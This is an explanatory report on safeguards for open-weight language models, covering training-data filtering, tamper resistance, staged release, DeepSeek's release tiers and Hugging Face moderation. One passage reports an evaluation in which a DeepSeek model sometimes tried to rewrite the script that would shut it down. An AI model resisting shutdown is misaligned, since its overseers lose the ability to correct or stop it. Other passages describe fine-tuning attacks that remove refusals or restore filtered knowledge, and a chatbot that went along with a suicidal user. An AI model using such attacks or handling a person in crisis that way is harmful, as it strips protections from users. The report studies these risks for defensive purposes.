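EleutherAI, which had released GPT-J with little more than a written warning, tested the idea four years later with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without specialist material related to biological weapons.

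### A filter in two stages

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about virology, genetic engineering and related laboratory methods, as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Its makers had also collected 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects, which the researchers used to decide what to remove from the training data.

The filter begins with a word search. The researchers had a language model pick out 6,178 technical terms from thousands of the papers, choosing terms that rarely appear in general text, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly". About 92 percent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training text without further checks.

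A classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then scored each remaining document between 0 and 1, and the filter removed anything above 0.0105. The researchers set the cut-off this low because they preferred losing harmless text to keeping dangerous text. Building the filter and running it on all the training text added 0.83 percent to the computing needed to train a model.

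### What the filtered models knew

Every model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. The last stage of training, which covered 50 billion of those tokens, included a larger share of scientific papers. The strong filter used only the word list and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.4 percent of documents in the main stage and 9.4 percent in the last. The weak filter differed only in the last stage, where it used the classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless. This reduced the share removed in that stage to about 5 percent. The researchers made up the shortfall so that all the models trained on the same amount of text.

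| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

Guessing would score about 25 percent on the biology tests, but models can do better without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer, for example, scored 46 percent on the original WMDP-Bio questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 multiple-choice questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored close to chance on that version but still well above it on multiple choice, so they may have kept some of the knowledge.

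Filtering had little effect on general ability. The weak filter's apparent gain came almost entirely from one reading test, and scores on the other three tests barely changed, so the gain isn't good evidence that filtering improves general ability.

### Putting the knowledge back

The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the papers that WMDP-Bio's makers had collected, the most relevant text they could have chosen, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this throughout, whereas defences added after training usually fail within several hundred steps.

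The most important comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model further to scramble its internal processing of a chosen topic. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, it quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. A hospital or bank that adapts a filtered model to its own records is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

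Casper told the University of Oxford that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This is a stronger claim than the paper makes. Deep Ignorance acknowledges that 300 million tokens is not very many and that other attacks would probably work better. The attack took 17 hours on two processors, so an attacker would not need much computing power.

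O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the obstacle instead, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates what an attacker would spend, since it includes writing the test questions, and the papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public database. Truly dangerous material would be harder to collect, but one capable team could do the work and share the result.

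### Information in the prompt

A model that learned no virology in training can still use information about it in a prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A chatbot with web search could find such passages itself.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, because it disrupts how the model processes the topic, wherever the information comes from. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

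O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the passage doesn't need the model to repeat it. This argument is convincing when one paragraph contains the answer, but less so when the user needs help combining dozens of papers.

### Harmless documents and the gpt-oss filter

The filter also removed a lot of harmless text. In the 2026 version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues print random examples of what the weak filter discarded, including a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. Losing these hardly matters, but the filter also removed an article on combining antibiotics and a study of patients with hepatitis B. A clinic would want its model to have learned from texts like these, yet losing them would barely change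 the model's scores on the general tests.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company reused its GPT-4o filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not halved the biology data. After they removed the refusals from both, the two models did about equally well on biology.

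This is mainly evidence against halving the biology text. Scientific papers repeat one another, so a fact that disappears with one paper will often survive in another. Casper and colleagues also report that filtering niche scientific topics, rather than whole fields, has not produced durable safeguards. A developer may therefore have to remove a broad field to get much protection, which would also remove more of the material that doctors and biologists need. But Wallace and colleagues suggest that if halving the biology text made little difference, an attacker may not gain much quickly by adding more.

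### Smaller replications in 2026

Casper and O'Brien led the original experiment and were also the first two names on the review that rates filtering so highly, so results from other teams are especially valuable. Two teams tested filtering in 2026 by trying to remove medical knowledge, because small models can learn enough medicine for researchers to measure how much filtering takes away.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. A gardening article with one sentence on food poisoning would lose only that sentence. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of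 the computing. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging because gpt-oss-120b is about 17 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

Rathi and Radford's models also show that filtering can be dangerous when a model still answers questions about what it hasn't learned. They often answered medical questions, and one explained that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A filtered model that people can ask about their health therefore still needs refusal training. This training worked well after token filtering. The model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

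The other team, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), found in *DETER* that filtering alone was easy to undo. A filtered model with about one billion weights needed training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one.

This seems to conflict with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the experiments measured different things. Predicting the next word of a medical paper depends partly on its style and vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts, and a model may need to see many papers to learn enough of those facts. The experiments also differed in model size and subject. Such differences are common in this field, and *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing tamper resistance, describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" because researchers use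 different attacks and measures. Until they agree on a standard attack, a claim that a model withstood a certain number of tokens applies only to the test that produced it.

Developers of biological models, which work with genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, already use filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the makers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. It is still unclear whether the results from language models carry over to these systems.

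### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering limits what a model learns, while other methods try to make it harder for someone to teach the model the missing material later. In one such method, called TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments because it was expensive and delicate, and because others' earlier tests had found that it resisted real fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

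Glarou and Jaggi had better results by changing the original training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the next piece of text more likely. After every 50 ordinary steps on filtered text, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents that the filter had removed, to make that text less likely. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

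| Defence, in a model with about one billion weights | Medical text needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with reversed steps during training | 2.09 million tokens | 20 times |

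The unlearning method was RMU, which pushes a finished model's internal response to a topic towards random noise. It added little at any model size. The advantage of reversed steps grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. There was little loss of general ability, although the model got somewhat worse at biology.

Twenty times is the best relative result among these methods, but 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the model's training data. An attacker could gather that much text from a few hundred papers. The result is also very recent (November 2026) and covers one subject and models far smaller than those people now download. It justifies trying the method at a larger scale, but not yet relying on it.

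Teaching a model false information did not work either. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the biology papers to include errors and trained models on the results. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test, perhaps because even false biology made them familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Why toxicity is different

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. A precise scientific fact comes from few documents, and a filter can remove most of them, but a propensity such as toxicity needs hardly any particular facts. The researchers tested another team's models, which had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and attackers could get past their safeguards by putting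 examples of the unwanted behaviour in the prompt. The researchers present the distinction as a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results.

Filtering toxic text can even make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford suggest that this is because abuse consists mostly of ordinary words. A model trained without medical text can learn to refuse when a prompt contains unfamiliar terms, but a model trained without abusive text can't rely on that cue to recognize abuse.

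In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding varying amounts of 4chan text to a model's training data. Models trained on more of it recognised toxic text better and represented toxicity more distinctly in their internal numbers. They wrote more toxic text at first, but standard methods for reducing toxicity then worked better on them. Too much toxic data weakened the benefit. GPT-4chan was very different because Kilcher fine-tuned a finished model on hate speech and did nothing to reduce its toxicity afterwards.

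For open-weight models, this finding is more useful to deployers than to anyone trying to stop abuse. It makes it easier for a company to keep its chatbot polite. But if a model represents toxicity clearly enough for a developer to reduce it, someone modifying the model to cause harm can probably increase it too.

### Whose text a toxicity filter removes

The mistakes toxicity filters make also affect some groups more than others. In a 2021 audit of C4, a widely used collection of web text, Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that the list of banned words used to filter it had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. A word list can't distinguish a slur used as an insult from a gay teenager's account of being called one. Classifiers also often mistake African American English for abuse. Also in 2021, Albert Xu and colleagues found that methods for making finished models less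 toxic made them worse at handling that dialect and text that mentions minority groups.

Filtering for toxicity may therefore produce a model that works less well for some of the people most often targeted by abuse, and that someone can still make abusive with brief fine-tuning. Checking which dialects and groups appear in a sample of the removed text would at least reveal the first problem before training begins.

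The same tools work for censorship. *Position* (2026), which argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally equipping censors, notes that simple keyword filters can remove particular facts or historical events from what a model learns. Users can see a refusal and object to it, but they may never notice that a model never learned about a subject. Developers could reduce this concern by publishing what they filtered and why. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none said precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the results.

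### What to build in for each harm

Developers have good reason to filter out training data about biological weapons, since filtering takes under 1 percent of the training computation and its effect survives harmless fine-tuning. Circuit breaking is worth adding to protect against dangerous passages in the prompt. In computer security, attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, so developers have to rely more on testing what the model can do and deciding whether to release it.

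Many developers don't yet filter training text for individual harms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and personal information from the model's training text, but leaves filters for individual harms to future versions. Removing personal information is still useful, because a model can't reveal a home address that wasn't in its training text.

For offensive content, it makes more sense to keep some toxic text in the training data, reduce toxicity afterwards and give deployers an adjustable filter such as gpt-oss-safeguard. These measures will not stop someone who wants a model that writes abuse.

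Filtering alone can't protect vulnerable users. The Chai character went along with a suicidal man, which takes no specialist knowledge. A developer could reasonably remove detailed descriptions of suicide methods, but removing everything about suicide could leave a model less able to recognise a person in crisis, much as removing toxic text makes models worse at recognising abuse. It would be better to keep the rest, train the model to respond supportively and direct people to help, and then test it in simulated crisis conversations. Chai's model had been fine-tuned on novels and erotica, so before release a developer could fine-tune a copy on similar fiction and repeat the tests to see whether the training lasts.

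## GPT-2, Inkling and DeepSeek: release in stages and under conditions

Besides testing and filtering a model before release, developers can release it in stages and learn from each stage before starting the next. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a base model trained on about eight million web pages. It released the smallest of four sizes, with 124 million weights, in February. The others followed in May (355 million), August (774 million) and November (1.5 billion).

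In the February announcement, OpenAI said people could use models like GPT-2 maliciously to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It was more worried about the larger versions because they wrote more coherently. Its researchers wanted time to analyse the risks and planned to use findings from the smaller models when deciding about the larger ones, according to VentureBeat.

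### What OpenAI learned between releases

OpenAI gave four university research groups early access to the full-size model. In November, it reported that researchers at Cornell had surveyed people on how credible they found GPT-2's text. The full-size model scored 6.91 out of 10. The 774-million-parameter version, which anyone could already download, scored 6.72, and the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07. OpenAI took the small gap between the two largest versions as a reason to publish the full-size model, an early example of the marginal-risk argument.

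A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on writings from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and found that it could produce propaganda for each. A group at the University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and another at the University of Texas studied whether GPT-2's output could still be detected statistically after fine-tuning.

OpenAI built a detector that identified about 95 percent of the full-size model's text, but did not consider it accurate enough to use alone. For example, suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, and the detector also wrongly flags 5 percent of human posts. It would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written.

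OpenAI also looked for misuse of GPT-2. It found people discussing the model as a tool for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had used it that way. The 774-million-parameter version had been public for only eleven weeks by then, and OpenAI could not see what people did with their copies.

In August, OpenAI had said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan to publish the largest one, but neither did. Extremists could already fine-tune the public version, which weakened the Middlebury result as a reason to stop. OpenAI had not said in advance what result would be bad enough to stop the release, so it is hard to tell whether the stages were a real test or only a delay.

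### Replication and the charge of exaggeration

Other people could build the full-size GPT-2 themselves. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, announced in June 2019 that he had trained a copy and would publish it. After talking to OpenAI and others, he decided not to, partly because he wanted to support a norm of caution. In August, two days after OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy. They estimated that the computing to train it cost about $50,000. They argued that others could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to help detect generated text.

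From the start, many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused it of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science when other groups were working on similar models. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University argued that GPT-2 was a normal step in a fast-moving field and that the press coverage was out of proportion.

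OpenAI replied that it knew others could reproduce the model. It called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right for GPT-2. But it argued that researchers would eventually need norms for publishing more dangerous models and should begin discussing them before they were urgent. In November it finished the staged release as planned, even though larger language models had come out since August, to give other developers a complete example to follow.

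The critics were mostly right about GPT-2 itself. Its text was often incoherent after a few paragraphs, and the delay protected few people once a copy was available. The argument about norms has held up better, since developers now face the same decision with models that can write working attacks. One of the feared uses also occurred with a different model in 2022, when Kilcher used GPT-4chan to automate abusive posts.

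### Steps that a developer can take back

OpenAI released a larger model at each step, and none of those releases could be undone. In July 2026, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposed widening access to a single model in stages, of which only the last is irreversible. The American company had recently published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small.

| Stage | What people can do | What the developer can still do |
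|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Selected defenders look for weaknesses and prepare fixes | Choose the users and end their access |
| Monitored API | The public sends prompts | Filter, keep records and suspend accounts |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers train their own versions on the company's servers | Monitor use, keep filters on and end access |
| Open weights | Anyone copies, runs and alters the model | Publish advice and newer versions |

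The early stages are meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic, for example, let a small group of trusted organisations use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws before the public had access. Software companies get a similar head start when a researcher reports a flaw privately and doesn't publish it until it has been repaired. Thinking Machines would also let vetted safety researchers work directly with a model's weights, because researchers discovered how easily refusal training can be removed by doing such work.

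Hosted fine-tuning is the least familiar stage. It would let a hospital, for example, train a model on its own terminology without holding the weights. Thinking Machines accepts that this stage allows more misuse than an ordinary API, because a malicious customer could try to train the refusals away. But the altered model would still be on the company's servers, where staff could notice it and switch it off. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to favour the idea, though the reasoning doesn't depend on that.

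Staged release is hard to time. Defenders learn by using capable models, but every new group of users includes some who might misuse them. If the stages take too long, defenders will be studying a model that attackers no longer need. Thinking Machines therefore wants developers to move quickly and choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. A model can stay at one stage indefinitely or move on once defences have improved.

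Thinking Machines admits that it has not settled what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should stop the process, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. OpenAI left the same questions open in 2019. Without answers, a developer under commercial pressure can always decide that the evidence supports the next step.

### The three tests behind Inkling

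Thinking Machines asked whether publishing Inkling would add "material incremental risk" beyond existing open-weight models. It tested this in three ways.

The company's own evaluations covered weapons and cyberattacks, direct requests for harmful content, and harmful tasks in which the model used other software. One set paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. Without the harmless prompts, a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. Both models' results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

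Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. Handshake AI examined conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. According to Thinking Machines, none found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk. The company also said that, where the relevant comparison was with the safeguards of existing open models, none found Inkling's meaningfully weaker.

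For the third test, the company fine-tuned copies of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and cyber evaluations. The altered copies provided no new help and remained comparable to other open models. Thinking Machines describes training the copies to stop refusing but not to get better at biology or hacking, which makes the test closer to the one for Apertus than to OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. The test therefore doesn't show what a well-funded attacker could train Inkling to do.

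Because a model can add risk without being more capable than its rivals, Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, its ease of customisation, or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. It concluded that they would not. The published account gives no scores, so readers cannot check the comparison.

### DeepSeek's written conditions

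On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek, one of the best-known open-weight developers, published the conditions under which it would refuse to release weights. Its 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* begins by reaffirming its open-weight approach. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day and printed screenshots of the page before and after. The report includes no explanation from the company. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy or only its public summary, so the rules below are those it announced and may not be the ones it now follows.

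The policy covers four areas of risk:

- **Cyberattacks**, particularly attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks**, meaning help with designing, making, obtaining or spreading such weapons.
- **Harmful manipulation**, meaning persuasion or deception that affects large populations or people who make very important decisions.
- **Loss of control**, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

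In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and leading closed models, and places it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Ability in the area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safety measures, a test without filters and committee approval |
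| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek says it will not cross, regardless of how its model compares with others. The company based its red lines on a framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The red lines depend on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what it would enable those people to do.

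For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers safety measures that keep working after release, according to the journalist 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. Filtering the training data would fit that preference better than adding a filter to DeepSeek's website. The company must also consider a phased release. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports. Alibaba and Tencent have also said they will reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

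### Separate approval for weights and hosted service

Approval for DeepSeek's website or API does not cover the weights, which need a separate decision. A test mentioned in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) illustrates why. About a week before the policy came out, Concordia AI published an evaluation in which a DeepSeek model sometimes tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. It did so in 12 percent of trials with the provider's filters on and in 40 percent without them. The 12 percent figure is relevant to customers of DeepSeek's service, and the 40 percent figure to people who download the weights.

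DeepSeek requires every candidate for open release to be tested without service-level safeguards, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This is a sensible minimum, but as reported, this testing is less stringent than the tests OpenAI and Thinking Machines ran, because it leaves the refusal training in place.

DeepSeek also measures whether a model tends to use a dangerous ability. It distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that can and does (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). This distinction is useful for a hosted model, whose behaviour DeepSeek controls, but much less reassuring for downloadable weights, because anyone who modifies them can change the model's tendencies.

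DeepSeek's ethics committee, which must have at least seven members, has to approve the release of any L2 or L3 weights. Its members include management, security and legal staff as well as people from the model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Outside experts may attend when necessary. DeepSeek requires the staff who evaluate a model to be independent of those who manage its release, but the committee's regular members all work for a company that benefits from publishing popular models. 刘 doubts that companies will reliably keep safety promises to themselves when these conflict with commercial interests.

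DeepSeek must confirm in each model card that it assessed the model, summarise the results and give reasons for the release. Such cards would be more informative than most of those that Chae and colleagues surveyed. However, according to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models, so outsiders could not check the most important judgement.

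### A model in three tiers at once

Suppose DeepSeek scores a new model's ability to cause harm from 0 to 100. The scores here are invented, and a real decision would be less mechanical because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has no fixed numerical limits.

| Area | New model | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 71 | 64 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 48 | 56 | 70 | L1 |
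| Harmful manipulation | 82 | 74 | 80 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 43 | 58 | 66 | L1 |
| Average | 61 | 63 | 74 | Not used |

赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, reports that DeepSeek compares and classifies each area separately and does not use overall rankings. This prevents the new model from being placed in L1 and published with little further thought just because its average is below that of the strongest open model.

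The L3 rating for manipulation therefore blocks the release unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin. DeepSeek would also have to meet the L2 conditions because of the cyberattack score. It might still offer the model on its website, where filters could block a request for thousands of political messages, each tailored to one voter's fears.

Now suppose an American company launches a closed model that scores 90 for manipulation. DeepSeek's model falls to L2 in that area, although it is as persuasive as before and attackers have no new weights to download. The drop matters little in practice, because L2 also requires a red-line analysis. But if another developer then publishes open weights that score 85, DeepSeek's model falls to L1, and the rating no longer requires that analysis.

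### Does withholding a model protect anyone?

The second change makes sense if the marginal-risk argument is right. An attacker will use the most helpful model available. If an equally dangerous model is already on the internet, withholding another one doesn't limit the attacker, and it deprives defenders, researchers and ordinary businesses of a useful tool. On this view, Thinking Machines was right to publish Inkling once it had found that comparable or stronger models could already be downloaded.

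Two models with the same score on a hacking test may not be equally dangerous, because one that runs on a laptop would reach many more people than one that needs specialised hardware. DeepSeek's comparison of abilities could miss such differences, and so could a developer who compares models only in English. Thinking Machines' questions about accessibility and customisation help correct for this.

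Small increases that add up over a series of releases are also a problem for the argument. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers using open models cause 100 serious incidents a month, and that developers may publish any model that raises the current number by no more than 10 percent. The first release could raise the total to 110, the fourth to 146 and the eighth to 214, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

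DeepSeek's policy partly avoids this. A model that matches or passes the strongest open model is at least L2, so DeepSeek can't advance the open frontier without comparing the model with its red lines. 程 also reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one. But if a developer without such a policy publishes a model far beyond DeepSeek's red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model counts as L1 and can be released under ordinary procedures, even if it is also beyond the line.

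Whether that gap is a mistake depends on how soon someone else would publish an equal model. In the invented series, the fifth release would raise the total from about 146 incidents a month to 161. Holding it back would prevent about 15 incidents if a rival published an equal model a month later, and about 176 if nobody else could match it for a year. It would prevent almost none if an equal model were already public, and the Brown University copy put OpenAI close to that position in August 2019.

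Developers of a leading model usually have more time than that, because open models still trail the best closed ones by months. A browser maker can fix many flaws in that time, though hospitals and small companies may take longer to install the fixes. Delay is therefore most useful when defenders have specific work to do in the meantime, as they did with Mythos Preview.

A developer also can't treat its rivals' plans as fixed. If every company publishes because it expects the others to, each will have predicted correctly and would conclude that it caused little of the increase. A company that waits may persuade others to wait, as OpenAI persuaded Leahy. Persuasion is harder among large competitors in different countries, which gain more from going first and have less reason to trust each other.

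### Fixed safety tiers

Another approach is to set limits that stay the same whatever rivals release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose tiers of openness that depend on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Under a fixed limit, a model that gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon would be offered only through an API, no matter how many similar models were available. OpenAI's High threshold is a fixed limit, as are DeepSeek's red lines when the company applies them.

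In the invented series, a ceiling of 150 incidents a month would allow the first four releases and stop the fifth. No developer could exceed it by arguing that its own release raised the number only slightly. Companies would also know the limit during training, when they could still remove dangerous data, instead of learning at the end how their model compared with that month's rivals.

Fixed tiers are harder to apply than comparisons between models. A tester can often tell which of two models is better at hacking, but nobody can say with much confidence how many real attacks a model that scores 71 will lead to. A limit that is too low would block useful models, and one that is too high would take effect only after dangerous models had been released. The right limit also changes, because a model that would have been reckless to publish in 2026 may be fairly safe once most organisations use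 AI to find and fix their own security flaws.

If only cautious developers accept a fixed limit, users may move to less cautious ones. This risk is a strong reason for developers to agree on limits jointly. It is only a weak reason to give the limits up, because a developer can still hold back a model that nobody else has matched. Under the most defensible rule, developers could approve models well behind the open frontier by comparing them with models already openly available, provided they also check cost and ease of use. For any model that would advance the frontier, they should apply a limit they set and published before seeing the results.

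### Harms outside the four areas

DeepSeek's four areas do not include ordinary offensive content. A model could repeatedly write racist abuse and remain in L1, because the harmful manipulation area covers only manipulation of large populations and powerful decision-makers. A chatbot that goes along with one suicidal user would not count as harmful manipulation either. DeepSeek may address these harms through its training and its website's filters, but the harms do not affect whether it publishes the weights.

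This omission is reasonable for abusive text that someone deliberately requests, since one more open model adds very little to what people can already produce. But the marginal-risk argument applies to people who look for the most harmful model available, so it doesn't fit vulnerable users. The Belgian man who used Chai was using the app he had, not looking for a chatbot that would accept his suicidal thoughts, and the existence of other models with the same fault did not protect him. If a popular app adopts a newly released model that responds badly in a crisis, its users face a new danger.

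Thinking Machines deserves credit for having outsiders test such conversations. But its standard was that Inkling's safeguards should not be meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models, and a model can meet that standard while responding badly if the others do too. A fixed requirement would suit this harm better and would be easier to set than one for biological weapons. Testers can use scripted crisis conversations like those in the sample model-card warning, and the developer can decide beforehand what failure rate it will accept.

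## Hugging Face: what the host of a model can control

Developers decide whether to publish a model, but most people get it from a host, usually Hugging Face. A host can put a notice in front of a model, let the uploader screen visitors, or take the files down. In 2026 Hugging Face hosted thousands of models that people had deliberately modified to stop them refusing requests. That October it took down one version of GLM-5.3 and left similar ones online.

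### Measures on the download page

| Measure | Effect on a visitor | Who usually applies it |
|---|---|---|
| "Not For All Audiences" notice | Has to click through a message to see the page | The uploader |
| Gate with automatic approval | Shares a username and email address, then downloads | The uploader |
| Gate with manual approval | Waits for the uploader's decision | The uploader |
| Lower visibility | Is less likely to come across the model in feeds and the trending list | Hugging Face |
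| Disabled access | Can't download the files | Hugging Face |
| Account removal | Can't reach anything that uploader has published | Hugging Face |

The uploader controls the mildest measures. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and publishes it also decides whether visitors see a notice, whether the model is gated, and who gets access if it is. Hugging Face said in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that it might ask an uploader to gate a high-risk model or make it private. The company can also act alone, as it did when it blocked GPT-4chan.

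The notice tells visitors that the page "may contain potentially harmful and sensitive information". They can click past it, or turn off all such notices in their account settings. It is useful for offensive content because it lets people avoid text they don't want to read. It doesn't stop someone looking for attack code, and anyone who downloads the files with a script never sees it. Other users can propose adding the notice, but the uploader has to accept the change. Hugging Face's staff sometimes ask for it, as no-mad did for a text model in *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*.

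According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the site automatically approves all requests for access to a gated model unless the uploader chooses to review them. Automatic approval gives the uploader a list of names and email addresses but rejects nobody. With manual approval, the uploader can ask applicants about their employer, country and purpose, and can reject them. Uploaders can also revoke access later, which prevents new downloads but doesn't remove files the person has already saved.

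Any logged-in visitor can report a model. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that the report opens a public discussion on the model's page, where the uploader can read and answer it. In June 2024, the site had 565 such reports across 774,384 public models and datasets, or about one for every 1,400. Users closed most of them without staff help. Hugging Face's *Reports on the Hub* (2024) presents this as promising self-governance, and it does work for honest mistakes. One uploader who had forgotten the audience notice replied, "Sorry, added". But people looking for a hacking model have little reason to report one.

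Hugging Face's *Building a model card* recommends a card but tells uploaders that they can publish without one. The site has an optional field for naming the model that an uploader started from, and filling it in links the two models' pages. Making that field compulsory for altered models would be an easy improvement. A developer who came across hakurei's version of GPT-J, whose card had no warning, could then at least have followed a link to EleutherAI's page for the original.

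eSafety's *Hugging Face* reports that the site also works with a security company, Protect AI, to scan uploads for malicious code. These scans help protect the computers of people who download the files, but they don't test what the model will write.

Account removal is the most severe measure, since the uploader loses harmless models and datasets along with the harmful ones. The uploader can complain to Hugging Face or go to an outside dispute body. Removing an account or disabling a single model does not affect copies elsewhere.

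### What the content policy forbids

Hugging Face updated its rules a year after the GPT-4chan dispute. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) named consent as a core value, covering both what visitors see and how uploaders represent other people. The company also said it would intervene in disputes between users and uploaders only when necessary.

The current policy is dated April 10, 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, had recorded no change to it by October 21, 2026 on its page *Hugging Face Content Policy*. According to that page, the policy forbids hate speech, harassment, terrorist content, sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without a person's consent, publishing people's private information and infringing intellectual property.

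ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces two further rules, which concern hacking. One bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and the other bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", such as viruses.

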